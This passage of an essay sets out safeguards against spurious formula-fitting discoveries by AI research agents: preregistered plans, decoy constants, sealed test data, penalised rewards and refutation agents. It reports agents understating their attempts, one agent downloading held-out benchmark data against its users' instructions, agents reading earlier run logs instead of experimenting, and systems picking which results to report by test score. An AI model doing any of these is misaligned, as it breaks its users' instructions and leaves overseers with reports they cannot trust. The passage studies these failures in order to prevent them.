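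Wei and colleagues' program also guards against an agent that understates its attempts. It compares how many tests the agent declared, how many its log shows and how many the code actually ran, then corrects for the largest number. In the worked claim, an agent might declare one formula and log 2,000 proposals while its program calculated 300 million values, so the correction should use 300 million.

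#### Fixing the search and adding decoys

The agent should state its formula space before it sees the target. Wei and colleagues' agents must first write a plan that includes the question, the data, the number of tests and the conditions for success. The program then computes a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters it, before reading the outcome data. A physicist could ask an agent which constants and operations a theory of quark mixing might plausibly use, and record the answer before supplying the phase. This separation is imperfect because a language model has probably read the phase's value in training.

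Agents sometimes have good reasons to extend a search. Wei and colleagues allow revised analyses after a failure, but each one adds to the running total of tests. If a revision passes, the program checks it again against the final total, and then on data not used in the search. The same rule would let an agent searching for formulas add logarithms after the four basic operations had failed, but the new match would have to be striking even given the number of formulas tried in both searches.

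These systems have no direct equivalent of automatic decoy runs. A designer could mix 19 real constants with 19 decoys, label them from 1 to 38 and give the agent no physical description of them. If the agent claims about as many laws for the decoys as for the real constants, its claims are worthless. The test works only if the agent would not recognise the real constants.

#### Sealing the test data

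Instructions alone do not keep an agent away from test data. DiscoveryAgent downloaded the held-out results of a protein benchmark after its users had told it not to. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round, and the researchers restored the last clean version, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a similar problem. ARIA's agents had to discover the laws of invented worlds by experiment, but some tried to read the logs of earlier runs instead, and ARIA then isolated each run.

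*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of what neural networks learn about fluids, shows how software can enforce the rule. For two of its three experiments, the code opened the test data only if the researchers had registered their plan and left it unchanged. A fixed script then opened each test set exactly once. A designer could withhold the last digits of a newly calculated mathematical constant in the same way.

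The safest data for testing a result are data that do not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to studies that use language models as measuring instruments. In such studies, a researcher can reword the instructions to a model until it gives the desired answer. Under the proposal, the researcher must register the instructions first and then use the next suitable model that a company releases. In tests on two questions with known answers, about 73% of the manipulations that had worked on one model failed on the next. When Thomas, Gligorić and Shah registered their own experiment in advance, six of seven manipulations failed.

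For a measured constant, the equivalent is to publish, before the next measurement, the formula, the tolerance and the result that would refute it. Switching to a newer language model would help less, because its training data probably includes the same constants and numerology.

#### Rewards and refutation

An agent rewarded for closeness of fit can increase its reward by trying more formulas. In the worked claim, a search ten times as large would reduce the error of the closest chance match about tenfold. Real systems have similar faults. Luo and colleagues found that two AI research systems chose which experiments to report partly by test score, and favoured high scores even when the training or validation results were weak. ARIA's scoring counted the correct laws that an agent proposed and took the best of three runs, but did not penalise false laws. This scoring may be adequate for measuring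 what an agent can discover, but it would be a bad way to train one.

Description length suggests a better reward, equal to the bits of precision that a formula reproduces minus the bits needed to pick it out of everything the agent searched. A match ten times closer adds 3.3 bits to the reward, but searching ten times as many formulas subtracts 3.3 bits, so enlarging the search brings no gain on average. The agent should also lose points for each law it claims for a decoy, but none for reporting that it found no law. Nobody appears to have trained a formula-searching agent this way.

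A separate agent should have the sole task of refuting the result and be rewarded for finding real faults. Guo and colleagues tested the value of refutation by removing that step from their system on six tasks that involved tuning machine-learning programs. They rescaled each task's scores so that the best version of the system received 100 and the worst 0. The average fell from 77 to 36 without the refutation step. The full system did better than the version without it on four tasks, equally well on one and worse on one. This is encouraging, but the scores measure how well the programs performed, not how many false discoveries the refutation step prevented.

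Where possible, ordinary code should make the final decision to report a match. Wei and colleagues built 150 brain-imaging claims with deliberate flaws, such as a small sample or an effect that appeared only after many tests. Language-model judges and simple significance rules accepted between 23% and 38% of these claims, while a program with fixed rules accepted at most 3%.

### Objections

These checks cost money, and Fa and Culjak may be too optimistic in replying that an agent can attempt refutations at the same near-zero cost as new analyses. Queen and colleagues found their system so expensive that they did not test what each part contributed. Most of the reviewer's questions cost much less to answer. Calculating the expected number of matches takes one line of arithmetic. The 300 million values in the worked claim would fill about 2.4 gigabytes, so an ordinary computer could store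 them in order and look up a million decoys quickly. Only the few formulas that survive these steps need a new measurement or repeated runs of a language model.

Even a log kept honestly can be incomplete, because a user may have deleted earlier runs or the model may have learned the formula in training. Replaying the agent's choices, as Gunsilius and colleagues do, does not help with a single constant. The reviewer should therefore count the formulas that the agent's language could express, and use the log only to raise that count.

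A refuting agent may also miss the same errors as the agent it checks. Wei and colleagues found that language-model judges endorsed differences between two groups of patients even after being shown evidence that the groups came mostly from different scanning sites, which could have produced the differences. Reed and colleagues recommend using a different model for verification, but two models trained on the same literature may both treat π − 2 as a natural value. Counting values, running decoys and comparing new digits do not depend on a model's judgement of what is natural. For the remaining judgements, a designer can test the refuting agent on a mixture of planted laws and formulas known to be spurious.

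The last objection is that strict checks might discard a discovery like Balmer's formula. That formula would have passed, because it correctly predicted further spectral lines. But a reviewer with a rigid tolerance of 2σ would have rejected Koide's relation in the early 1980s, about ten years before a better measurement agreed with it.

Wei and colleagues' strictest standard withheld 59% of the claims that the scientific literature supports. However, 87% of the withheld claims had failed to replicate in the independent data. Some of them may be wrong, or the new samples may have been too small to show the effect.

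How strict a check should be depends on what happens to the formulas that pass it. Suppose agents submit 1,000 formulas, of which five are exact laws and the rest are coincidences. A lenient check that passes 80% of the laws and 1% of the coincidences would keep four laws and about ten coincidences. A strict check that passes 40% of the laws and 0.01% of the coincidences would keep two laws and almost no coincidences. The lenient check is better for choosing which formulas to test again, and the strict check is better for deciding which to announce as discoveries.

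If reviewers aren't ready to call a formula a discovery, they could list it as unresolved instead of discarding it, along with its prediction and the result that would refute it. For Koide's relation, the entry would have included the predicted tau mass, which the 1992 measurement would have tested with no extra work.
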